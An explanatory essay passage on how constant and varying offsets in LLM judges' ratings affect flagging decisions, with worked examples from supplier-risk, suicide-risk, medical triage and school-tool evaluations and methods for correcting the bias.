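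When the threshold is high, the gap changes the result for few cases, but those cases may be most of the flags. If human ratings of 10,000 suppliers follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a model rates each supplier half a point lower, the number of flags at a threshold of 5 falls from about 2,525 to 1,587, a loss of 37%. At a threshold of 8, it falls from about 38 to 14, a loss of nearly two-thirds. This problem can affect estimates of rare harms and rates that count only high scores, such as Bloom's share of transcripts scoring at least 7 out of 10.

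Small constant errors in medical tests can be expensive. *Calibration*, an article on laboratory methods, reports a Mayo Clinic study of blood calcium tests. In tests on about 3.55 million patients a year, a bias of 0.1 to 0.5 milligrams per decilitre could cost $60 million to $199 million annually. A normal result is around 9.5, so a bias of 0.1 is an error of about 1%. The cost presumably arises because the bias moves patients across the cut-off for further tests.

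### Missed danger and wasted review

In all seven disagreements at 3.5, the model rated the risk lower than the panel did. If the panel is right, the company overlooks seven answers that it should have followed up and does no needless reviews. A model that rated risk too high would cause needless reviews instead. The two errors are seldom equally serious, because a needless review takes an analyst an hour or two, while an overlooked weakness might lead to a breach.

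*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which compares 32 measures of performance, recommends reporting one that takes such costs into account, such as net benefit, alongside measures of ranking and calibration. In the terms of the supplier example,

net benefit = (correct flags − w × false flags) / number of cases

where w is the cost of a needless review divided by the benefit of catching a real problem. Suppose that catching one problem is worth five needless reviews, so w is 0.2, and take the panel's nine flags as correct.

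| Policy | Correct flags | False flags | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow up nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the models' average | 2 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Use ChatGPT alone | 5 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Follow up everything | 9 | 9 | 0.40 |

The company would do better to ignore the models and follow up all 18 answers, as long as catching a problem is worth more than about 1.3 needless reviews, or 2.25 if the alternative is using ChatGPT alone. For a less serious risk, the models' short list might be the better choice.

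The example fits a general pattern that *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* explains for medical predictions. Doctors who use a model that underestimates risk can do worse than if they treated everyone, particularly when the condition is common relative to the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If the model overestimates risk and the condition is rare relative to that threshold, they can do worse than if they treated nobody.

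### Suicide risk and errors in both directions

A model whose errors are balanced can still miss dangerous cases. VERA-MH, an automated test of how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, shows this even though its judge agrees well with clinicians. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had language models play users in 90 conversations with chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human help. They rated the chatbot's behaviour on each aspect as good, imperfect but unlikely to hurt anyone, "high potential for harm", or "not relevant". LLM judges rated the same conversations with the same instructions.

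Krippendorff's α was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between their consensus and the main judge, GPT-4o. In the 380 comparisons that excluded "not relevant" ratings, GPT-4o was harsher than the consensus 25 times and milder 25 times, so it had no overall tendency in either direction. The split was less even within single aspects. GPT-4o was harsher ten times and milder four times on guiding users to human help, and harsher five times and milder eight times on whether the chatbot had asked about suicidal thoughts when it needed to.

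The clinicians' consensus gave 106 ratings of "high potential for harm". The four judges that Bentley and colleagues tested each caught between 82 and 90 of these, so their sensitivity (the share of dangerous cases that a rater catches) was 77% to 85%. GPT-4o gave 98 such ratings in all, close to the clinicians' 106, but at least eight of them were for behaviour that the clinicians had rated differently. These false alarms offset most of its misses in the total. The total is accurate enough to estimate how often a chatbot behaves dangerously, but a developer who relied on one of these judges to find every dangerous reply would miss at least 16 of the 106.

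The study has limits that probably make the judges look better than they are. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, and trained together on the rating instructions. The conversations were simulated, and the users in them tended to repeat themselves.

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger problem with Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model from 2023. The study used 100 real transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis line for young people, all from female users aged 14 to 25. Four trained counsellors checked each transcript for 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness or a suicide plan. The number and weight of the factors gave a total score, which placed the person at low, moderate, high or very high risk. The sample deliberately included 25 transcripts from each level, and Mixtral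 assessed the same transcripts in the same way.

The model's results for very high risk depended on the prompt:

| Prompt | Agreement with people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.75 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| With examples | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

Specificity is the share of cases outside a category that the model correctly keeps out of it. Given only the question, Mixtral never wrongly placed anyone in the top category, but it missed 94% of the people who belonged there. It also rated about half of the people above low risk as low risk, so its errors were mostly underestimates, which are the dangerous kind.

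Thomas and colleagues report an agreement of 0.75, which looks respectable even though the sensitivity was only 0.06. They measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's α adjusted for how consistent the counsellors were with one another and how consistent the model was across repeated runs. Cohen's κ, calculated from the sensitivity and specificity, would be only about 0.09. The plain share of matching decisions would be about 76%, because three-quarters of the transcripts were not in the top category and the model was right about all of those. A model that never used the top category would score almost as well, at about 75%.

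The scoring may be part of the explanation. A suicide plan and four other important factors each add three points to the total, and the remaining factors each add one. Very high risk begins at 12 points, and the median total for people in that category was 14. Missing one three-point factor would lower that median total to 11, below the threshold. When given only the question, Mixtral found a suicide plan in 4% of the cases where the counsellors had found one.

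In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies and reported that chatbots rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high. These opposite errors could cancel out, leaving a mean offset near zero even though the model underrates the people who need help most urgently.

However, the finding rests on one small study. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* (Lauderdale, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of four fictional veterans by 42 clinicians from an earlier study with ratings by ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini, each of which rated every case ten times. On a scale from 1 to 9, the clinicians rated the most acute case 8.7 and the models rated it 8.2. The clinicians rated the least acute case 5.8 and the models rated it 7.6.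 These errors only partly cancel, because the second is more than three times as large. The half-point gap on the most acute case is also weak evidence, because the researchers' test treated repeated runs of three models as 30 independent raters.

The overrating is clearer, and it affected the recommendations. GPT-4o recommended hospitalizing all four veterans, including the one clinicians judged to be at intermediate acute risk. Too much caution can also harm patients, who may lose their freedom needlessly and be less willing to ask for help again.

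A larger test of medical advice found both errors at once. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service was given descriptions of patients and chose among four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. In cases with one clearly correct level, it rated 52% of emergencies too low and 65% of non-urgent cases too high. Most of these errors were by one level, so in a sample with equal numbers of emergencies and non-urgent cases they would largely cancel, leaving an average error only slightly above a tenth of a level. Yet half of the emergency patients would have been told to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

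Random errors would produce some of this pattern, because errors at the ends of a scale can go in only one direction. But random errors should be at least as common in the middle, where they can go both ways, and the service was right in 93% of semi-urgent cases and 77% of urgent ones, so they probably don't explain all of it. The figure for emergencies is less certain because it comes from only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors involved a severe asthma attack. In a further test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the service made no such errors in 128 answers.

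### Too many alarms in schools

MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools and uses 21 LLM judges to check their output. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as a wrong fact, excessive praise or a mishandled crisis, and gives a pass or fail. Analysts then review the failures to decide whether to change the product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges were too strict. Over six months, they flagged 140,000 failures, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them.

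The judges raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 invented test cases, and only 24 of the flags were correct, a precision of 0.6%. An analyst would have to read about 167 flags to find one real failure. By the net benefit formula, these flags were worse than having no flags unless finding one real failure was worth at least 166 false alarms.

Even a fairly accurate judge can have precision this low. Suppose that ten replies in 10,000 contain a real failure, and a judge catches all ten but also fails 1% of the good replies. It then flags about 110 replies, only 9% of them correctly. Since real failures are rare in a mature product, a judge that is slightly too strict can fill most of the queue with false alarms.

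Rohlfs and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that a judge should fail a reply only for a clear and serious fault. They also chose the best model for each kind of failure and, for most kinds, ran the judge up to five times and raised a flag only if every run failed the reply. After these changes, the judges raised 88 flags on the same cases and 43 were correct, which raised precision to 49%, or about two flags for each real failure caught.

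The improvement is large, but its exact size is somewhat uncertain because the team checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, and had used the same test cases to choose the new settings. To check that the judges had not become too lenient, the researchers also wrote 570 replies with obvious, serious failures. The new judges caught all of them, but the set contained no borderline failures, which a more lenient judge is most likely to miss.

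Rohlfs and colleagues accepted that risk because the flags only guide later changes to the product. Separate systems alert teachers when a student types something worrying. The researchers write that requiring every run to agree would be unsuitable for such alerts, where a missed case might leave a child in danger.

### When the offset does no harm

If the company decides in advance how many answers to review, an offset has no effect on which ones it chooses, because only the order of the ratings counts. With time for nine reviews, it would choose the nine answers that the models rate highest. Five of these are among the panel's nine, and the other four would still be chosen if the offset were removed.

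An offset is also harmless if the company sets the threshold on the model's own scale. It needs a sample of cases that people have already labelled as worth following up or not, and it then looks for the model rating that best separates the two groups. For the models' average, with the panel's nine flags as the labels, the choices include these:

| Threshold on the models' scale | Flags | Correct | Needless | Missed |
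|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 2.4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.4 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.15 | 17 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

A threshold of 2.4 is better than 3.5 however the company weighs missed problems against needless reviews, because it catches three more problems without any needless reviews. Whether to go lower depends on that weighting. If missing a problem is more than twice as bad as a needless review, 1.15 is the best of the four thresholds, although the company would then follow up every answer but one. A company should check its choice on new cases, because a threshold that suits these 18 answers may suit others less well.

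*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses this approach to catch wrong answers to mathematics problems. A separate model scores each step of a solution, and labelled solutions are used to set how low the score can fall before it triggers an alarm. One method in the study sets a single threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below a chosen limit, without anyone needing to know what a given score means in human terms. The rate stayed within the limit both for a model that solved 90% of the problems and for one that solved 26%, and the method caught wrong answers earlier than some more complicated methods.

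A threshold set this way applies only to the judge the company chose it for. At MagicSchool, a supplier upgraded the model behind the judge of factual accuracy, and the share of replies that passed fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The replies had not become less accurate, but the analysts had to investigate to be sure.

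## Whether the gap can be corrected

If a model rates suppliers 1.66 points lower than analysts do, the obvious remedy is to add 1.66 to each of its ratings and leave the threshold alone. This assumes that the gap is about the same for every supplier. It makes the model's average equal to the analysts' by construction, so the useful test is whether their decisions also agree.

### Adding 1.66 points to the supplier ratings

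With a threshold of 3.5, the models' average flags two of the 18 answers before the correction and six after it. Five of the six are among the nine that the panel flagged. The panel rated the sixth, on data management, 3.4. The corrected average still misses four of the panel's nine: hardware inventory, secure configuration, browsers and email, and antimalware. The number of decisions that differ from the panel's falls only from seven to five.

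The result also depends on the exact size of the correction. The 95% interval for the average gap runs from 1.39 to 1.92 points. Adding 1.39 flags only the same five answers, while adding 1.92 flags ten, half of them needlessly.

The company also has to choose which people to match, because each group of professionals implies a different correction:

| Panel to match | Points added | Differing decisions before | Differing decisions after |
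|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 professionals | 1.66 | 7 | 5 |
| Senior and expert | 1.93 | 11 | 7 |
| Less experienced | 1.18 | 2 | 5 |

When the less experienced group's ratings are the benchmark, the correction closes the average gap completely but makes the decisions worse, because it adds three needless flags and catches no new cases.

A correction calculated for several models together can also be badly wrong for one of them. ChatGPT's own offset is only −0.68, and without any correction it flags five of the nine answers the panel flagged. Adding 0.68 to its ratings adds one needless flag, while adding the five-model figure of 1.66 makes it flag 17 of the 18 answers.

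Adding 1.66 points to each rating improves the decisions so little because the gap varies from 2.52 points for the hardware inventory to 0.28 for awareness training. After the correction, the rating for the hardware inventory is still 0.86 points too low, and the rating for awareness training is 1.38 points too high.

Pinto and colleagues write that the models' bias may appear particularly where people perceive high risk. Their ratings hardly support this. The gap averages 1.66 points both for the nine answers that the panel rated 3.5 or higher and for the other nine. For the three answers the panel considered riskiest, it averages 1.34. The senior professionals' ratings fit the claim slightly better, with a gap of 2.04 points in the upper half and 1.83 in the lower half. But regression to the mean alone can produce such a pattern when answers are sorted by the human rating.

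The gap depends on how high the models' own ratings are. It averages 2.01 points over the nine answers they rated lowest and 1.30 over the nine they rated highest. Chance errors could exaggerate this pattern, but it remains when the answers are sorted by the average of the model and human ratings, with gaps of 1.94 and 1.37. The answers the models rated lowest therefore need the largest correction, whereas a constant would correct every answer by the same amount.

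### Offsets differ between judges

An offset measured for one judge is a poor guide to another's, even when both use the same instructions. Tiwari gave two judges the same rubric, but Qwen2.5-7B scored the texts 9.5 points higher than people did, while LLaMA-3-8B scored them 23.0 points higher. The nine human raters' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97, so noise in the human ratings can't explain the difference.

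Subtracting each judge's average offset from its scores would correct its average but little else. The confidence intervals that Tiwari reports imply that the differences from the human scores have a standard deviation of about 24 points for LLaMA and 22 for Qwen, and the subtraction would not reduce that spread. It also would not change their correlations with the human scores, 0.28 and 0.34, so these judges would still order the texts poorly.

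More capable models differ as well. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models explained why some kinds of merchant are riskier than others for a payment network. The models then scored the quality of one another's explanations out of 10, as did 26 experts from the payments industry. The models' scores were 0.46 points higher on average, and higher in 23 of the 25 combinations of judge and author. These scores are for the explanations, not the merchants' risk, so the higher scores mean the models were more lenient than the experts.

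Subtracting the average offset of 0.46 would work poorly for several of these judges. When scoring its own explanations, GPT-5.1 was only 0.01 points below the experts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.14 above them. After the subtraction, GPT-5.1's score for itself would be 0.47 too low and Gemini's would still be 0.68 too high. Hiding the authors' names only reduced the average offset to 0.43.

Wang and colleagues tried to estimate each judge's offset without experts, who cost more than models, by comparing its score with the average of the other four judges. GPT-5.1 scored its own explanations 0.33 points below that average. Raising its score to correct for this would have moved it away from the experts' ratings, because it was the other judges that scored too high. Deviations from such a consensus add up to zero across the judges for every explanation, so the method can't detect leniency that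 all the judges share. It can identify an unusual judge, but only human ratings or some other outside standard can show the direction of the whole group's error.

They also had four years of payment data on fraud, disputed charges and refunds, which gave them an outside standard for the merchants' risk itself. However, they compared these data with the models' risk levels only by rank correlation, which was between 0.49 and 0.77 and can't be used to correct the level of the ratings.

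### Offsets differ with the material and the quantity

The same judge may need opposite corrections for different authors. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, compared feedback on programming students' answers from nine teaching assistants and from OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. Three researchers scored the 360 messages without knowing who had written them, and o1 scored them too. Compared with the researchers, o1 scored the assistants' feedback too low and its own too high, and both differences were statistically significant. These errors would partly cancel in an average over all the messages, and subtracting that average from every score would increase the error for either the assistants' feedback or o1's.

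Separate corrections for the assistants and for o1 would be better but still incomplete. The researchers scored one assistant's feedback 9.63 out of 10 on average and another's 7.03, while o1 rated the two about equally good. A single correction for all assistants would not fix that error.

Sometimes the evidence is too weak to decide whether two groups need separate corrections. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, GPT-5's offsets of 0.33 points for work done with GPT models and 0.15 for work done with Claude models did not differ significantly. Using separate offsets would still change the comparison between the two groups considerably. In the sample that people also rated, the GPT work scores 0.29 points higher than the Claude work in GPT-5's ratings, but only 0.12 higher in the human ratings.

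The study's main results didn't depend on this choice. Its participants were split evenly between the two model families, so a bias towards one family affected all the comparison groups equally and cancelled out. Adjusting for model family left the other estimates unchanged to four decimal places. A balanced design is safer than a correction because it doesn't require knowing the size of the bias.

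The offset can also depend on whether the model is estimating a probability or a quantity. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change the risk of a ransomware attack on smaller companies. They put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the human estimates, by as much as 70%.

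Adding a constant makes little sense for such quantities, since the gap is naturally a proportion. The errors also compound, because Murray and colleagues model risk as the product of the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes per year, the probability of success and the damage. If the probability were right but the other three quantities were each 30% too low, the total would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34 of its correct value, or 66% too low.

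Correcting these estimates would require assumptions that can't be tested with the study's data. The gap in total risk grew as the AI system became more capable, so a correction factor based on weaker systems would be too small for stronger ones. A panel of experts also estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attack scenarios modelled. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, so the target of any correction is uncertain too.

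### Fitting a line to the human ratings

If the gap changes steadily with the model's rating, linear regression can allow for it. It finds the straight line that predicts the panel's ratings from the model's with the smallest squared error:

predicted h = h̄ + r × (sₕ / sₘ) × (m − m̄)

For the 18 scenarios this gives

predicted h = 2.515 + 0.558 × m

where m is the average rating of the five models. A rating of 1.18, for the hardware inventory, becomes 3.17, and a rating of 4.26, for the software inventory, becomes 4.89. The correction is 2.0 points in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

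A fair comparison of the methods has to use scenarios that did not help to set the correction. One way is to leave out each scenario in turn, calculate the correction from the other 17, and apply it to the one left out. The typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error) are then:

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Use the models' ratings as they are | 1.74 |
| Ignore the models and use the panel's average for the other 17 | 0.64 |
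| Add the average gap | 0.55 |
| Fit a line | 0.45 |

Adding the average gap and fitting a line both remove most of the error, but so does ignoring the models and giving every answer the same rating, because the panel's ratings vary so little. Compared with using that single rating, adding the average gap lowers the error by less than a tenth of a point, and fitting a line lowers it by about a fifth of a point.

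The regression line does not improve the decisions. It flags seven answers at the threshold of 3.5, and the same five are correct. Adding 1.66 to the models' ratings flags the same answers as lowering the threshold to 1.84, and applying the regression flags the same answers as lowering it to 1.76. Any correction that preserves the order of the ratings is equivalent to moving the threshold. The models rate the hardware inventory second lowest, so no such correction can flag it without flagging nearly everything else.

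Regression also needs more human ratings than subtraction because it has to estimate a slope as well as a level. With 18 scenarios, the 95% interval for the slope is roughly 0.35 to 0.77. Leaving out just one scenario, the software inventory, lowers the slope from 0.56 to 0.38. The relationship may not be linear, but 18 points that mostly lie close together aren't enough to show whether it is.

The standard error determines how many labelled cases subtraction needs. The gaps vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.54 when 50 people rate each scenario, so estimating the average gap to within 0.1 points takes about (1.96 × 0.54 / 0.1)² ≈ 110 scenarios. If a different professional rated each scenario alone, the standard deviation would be about 2.5, and even a margin of 0.25 points would take nearly 400 scenarios. Both estimates hold only if the labelled cases resemble the ones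 the company will rate later.

The regression's predictions are less spread out than the human ratings, because the best guess for an uncertain case lies closer to the average. Here the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with 0.60 for the panel. Counts of high-risk answers based on the predictions therefore tend to be too low. At a threshold of 5, for example, the regression flags nothing, although the panel flags the software inventory.

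### Modelling why the gap varies

A correction can put cases in a different order only if it uses something besides the model's rating. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed such a method, called Bridge. It assumes that every case has an underlying score Zʰ that determines how people tend to rate it. The model's underlying score is a stretched version of the same score, shifted by features of the text:

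Zˡ = β × Zʰ + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

The features x might be the length of an answer or how positive it sounds. Each γ is how much its feature shifts the model's score relative to people's, and β is the amount of stretching.

Neither score can be observed directly, so the method works in three steps. The first is to estimate how likely the model is to give each possible rating, either from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers or by running it many times. The second is to convert those probabilities into Zˡ. The third is to fit an ordinal logistic regression to a sample of human ratings. This finds the values of β and γ that best explain the human ratings, together with the cut-offs on Zʰ at which people move from one rating to the next. People and the model have separate cut-offs, which can absorb a constant difference in severity. For a new case, the corrected score is

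Zʰ = (Zˡ − γ₁x₁ − γ₂x₂ − …) / β

and the cut-offs turn it into a probability for each human rating.

In an invented example, a model's risk score for a supplier falls by 0.5 for every 100 words in the supplier's answer, and β is 1. Supplier P gives a 300-word answer and scores 1.0, while supplier Q gives a 100-word answer and scores 1.5. Adding back the effect of length gives corrected scores of 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 for P and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 for Q. P is therefore the riskier supplier, but subtracting the same constant from both scores would have left Q ranked higher.

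Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on two collections of chatbot answers and found that it brought the judges' ratings closer to people's. Bridge helped even without any features, when it could only adjust the stretching and the cut-offs. They also derived a test of whether each γ differs from zero, so a company could check whether length affects its judge before correcting for it.

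The correction is meant to make the model match people, not to remove every preference that looks like a bias. If people and the model both prefer longer answers, removing that preference from the model alone would widen the gap between them. Matching people makes sense if human ratings are the standard, but it also copies people's mistakes.

Bridge assumes that people and the model respond to the same underlying quality, and that the chosen features explain where their ratings differ. If the model underrates hardware inventories for a reason the features don't capture, Bridge will not correct those ratings. Maia Polo and colleagues intend it for settings with few human labels, where retraining the judge would be impractical, but the number of labels needed grows with the number of values to estimate. A scale from 0 to 10 has ten cut-offs, so with β and two features, Bridge has 13 values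 to estimate. The 18 supplier scenarios would be far too few for that, even with 50 ratings of each, because the features vary only between scenarios.

### Correcting a count of yes-or-no judgements

Sometimes a judge only decides whether each reply is dangerous, and the goal is to estimate the share of dangerous replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. The paper discusses correct and incorrect answers, but the formula works for any two categories.

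Let θ be the share of replies that people would call dangerous, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge's flags are a mixture of dangerous replies that it caught and safe replies that it flagged by mistake, so the share it flags is

p = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose q₀ is 0.7 and q₁ is 0.9. Then p = 0.6 × θ + 0.3. If the judge flags 36% of replies, the estimate of θ is (0.36 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.6 = 10%. The raw figure is more than three times this estimate because most replies are safe and the judge wrongly flags 30% of those.

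| True share | Share the judge flags | Offset in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | +26 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |

The judge makes each kind of error at the same rate in every row, yet its offset changes in size and even direction. Subtracting a constant therefore fails when the share of dangerous replies changes. A company that measured an offset of 10 points on a test set where half the replies were dangerous would subtract 10 points from the judge's figure of 36% and report 26%, when the true share was 10%.

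Lee and colleagues similarly object that prediction-powered inference, a newer family of methods, can be biased if the labelled sample differs from the cases in use. In its simplest form, this method takes the judge's average rating over all the cases and subtracts the average difference between the judge's and people's ratings in the labelled sample. It works for numerical as well as yes-or-no ratings and can be more precise than the older formula.

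The older formula works only if the two error rates stay the same. If new dangerous replies are subtler, the judge's sensitivity might fall from 0.9 to 0.6. When 50% of replies are dangerous, the judge would then flag 45% of all replies, and the formula would give (0.45 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 25%, half the true share. The formula also requires q₀ + q₁ to be greater than 1, meaning only that the judge does better than guessing.

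The prevalence of rare harms is particularly difficult to estimate. A judge with a specificity of 0.70 flags 30% of replies even if none is dangerous. If the correction assumes that value but the actual specificity is 0.71, a true share of 1% produces slightly fewer than 30% flags, and the estimate falls below zero. Lee and colleagues set such negative estimates to zero.

### How many labels a corrected count needs

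The two error rates have to come from replies that people have labelled, and the uncertainty in them carries over to the estimate. When the judge has rated a very large number of replies, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[(1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled safe and dangerous replies. At a true share of 10%, with 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 24%. Lee and colleagues put the requirement for an interval narrower than 10 points at about 200 labels when the judge flags 30% of replies. By their own formula this takes roughly 180 of each kind, and the interval is that narrow only because they cut it off at zero.

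They recommend first labelling a small pilot sample, such as ten replies of each kind, and then spending the remaining effort on the kind that adds more uncertainty. For a rare harm, that is mostly the safe replies. Even with the best split, estimating a true share of 10% to within five percentage points would take about 840 labels with this judge.

People could reach the same precision without a judge by labelling about 140 randomly chosen replies, so correcting a judge this inaccurate is not worth the effort. If the judge's specificity were 0.98 instead of 0.70, about 50 labels would be enough by the same formula, although the formula is rough when a sample contains so few errors. Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, and a company should make that comparison before building a correction.

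### Why single cases stay wrong

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies are dangerous and the judge has the error rates above. It flags 90 dangerous replies and 270 safe ones, 360 in all. The formula corrects the estimated share of dangerous replies from 36% to 10%, but it doesn't change which replies are flagged. A reviewer still has 360 replies to read, three-quarters of them harmless, and ten dangerous replies are still unflagged. The reviewer can tell from the corrected estimate that the judge raised about 260 flags too many, but not which flags are wrong.

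Numerical ratings have the same limitation. If the five models give a new answer an average rating of 2, the regression predicts that the panel would rate it 3.6, with a 95% interval from about 2.8 to 4.4. That interval contains the threshold of 3.5, so the company can't tell whether its analysts would flag the answer. More labelled scenarios would make the regression line more accurate but narrow the interval only slightly, because most of its width comes from the scatter of the panel's ratings around the line. To be surer about this supplier, the company needs more information, which may mean asking an analyst to read the answer.
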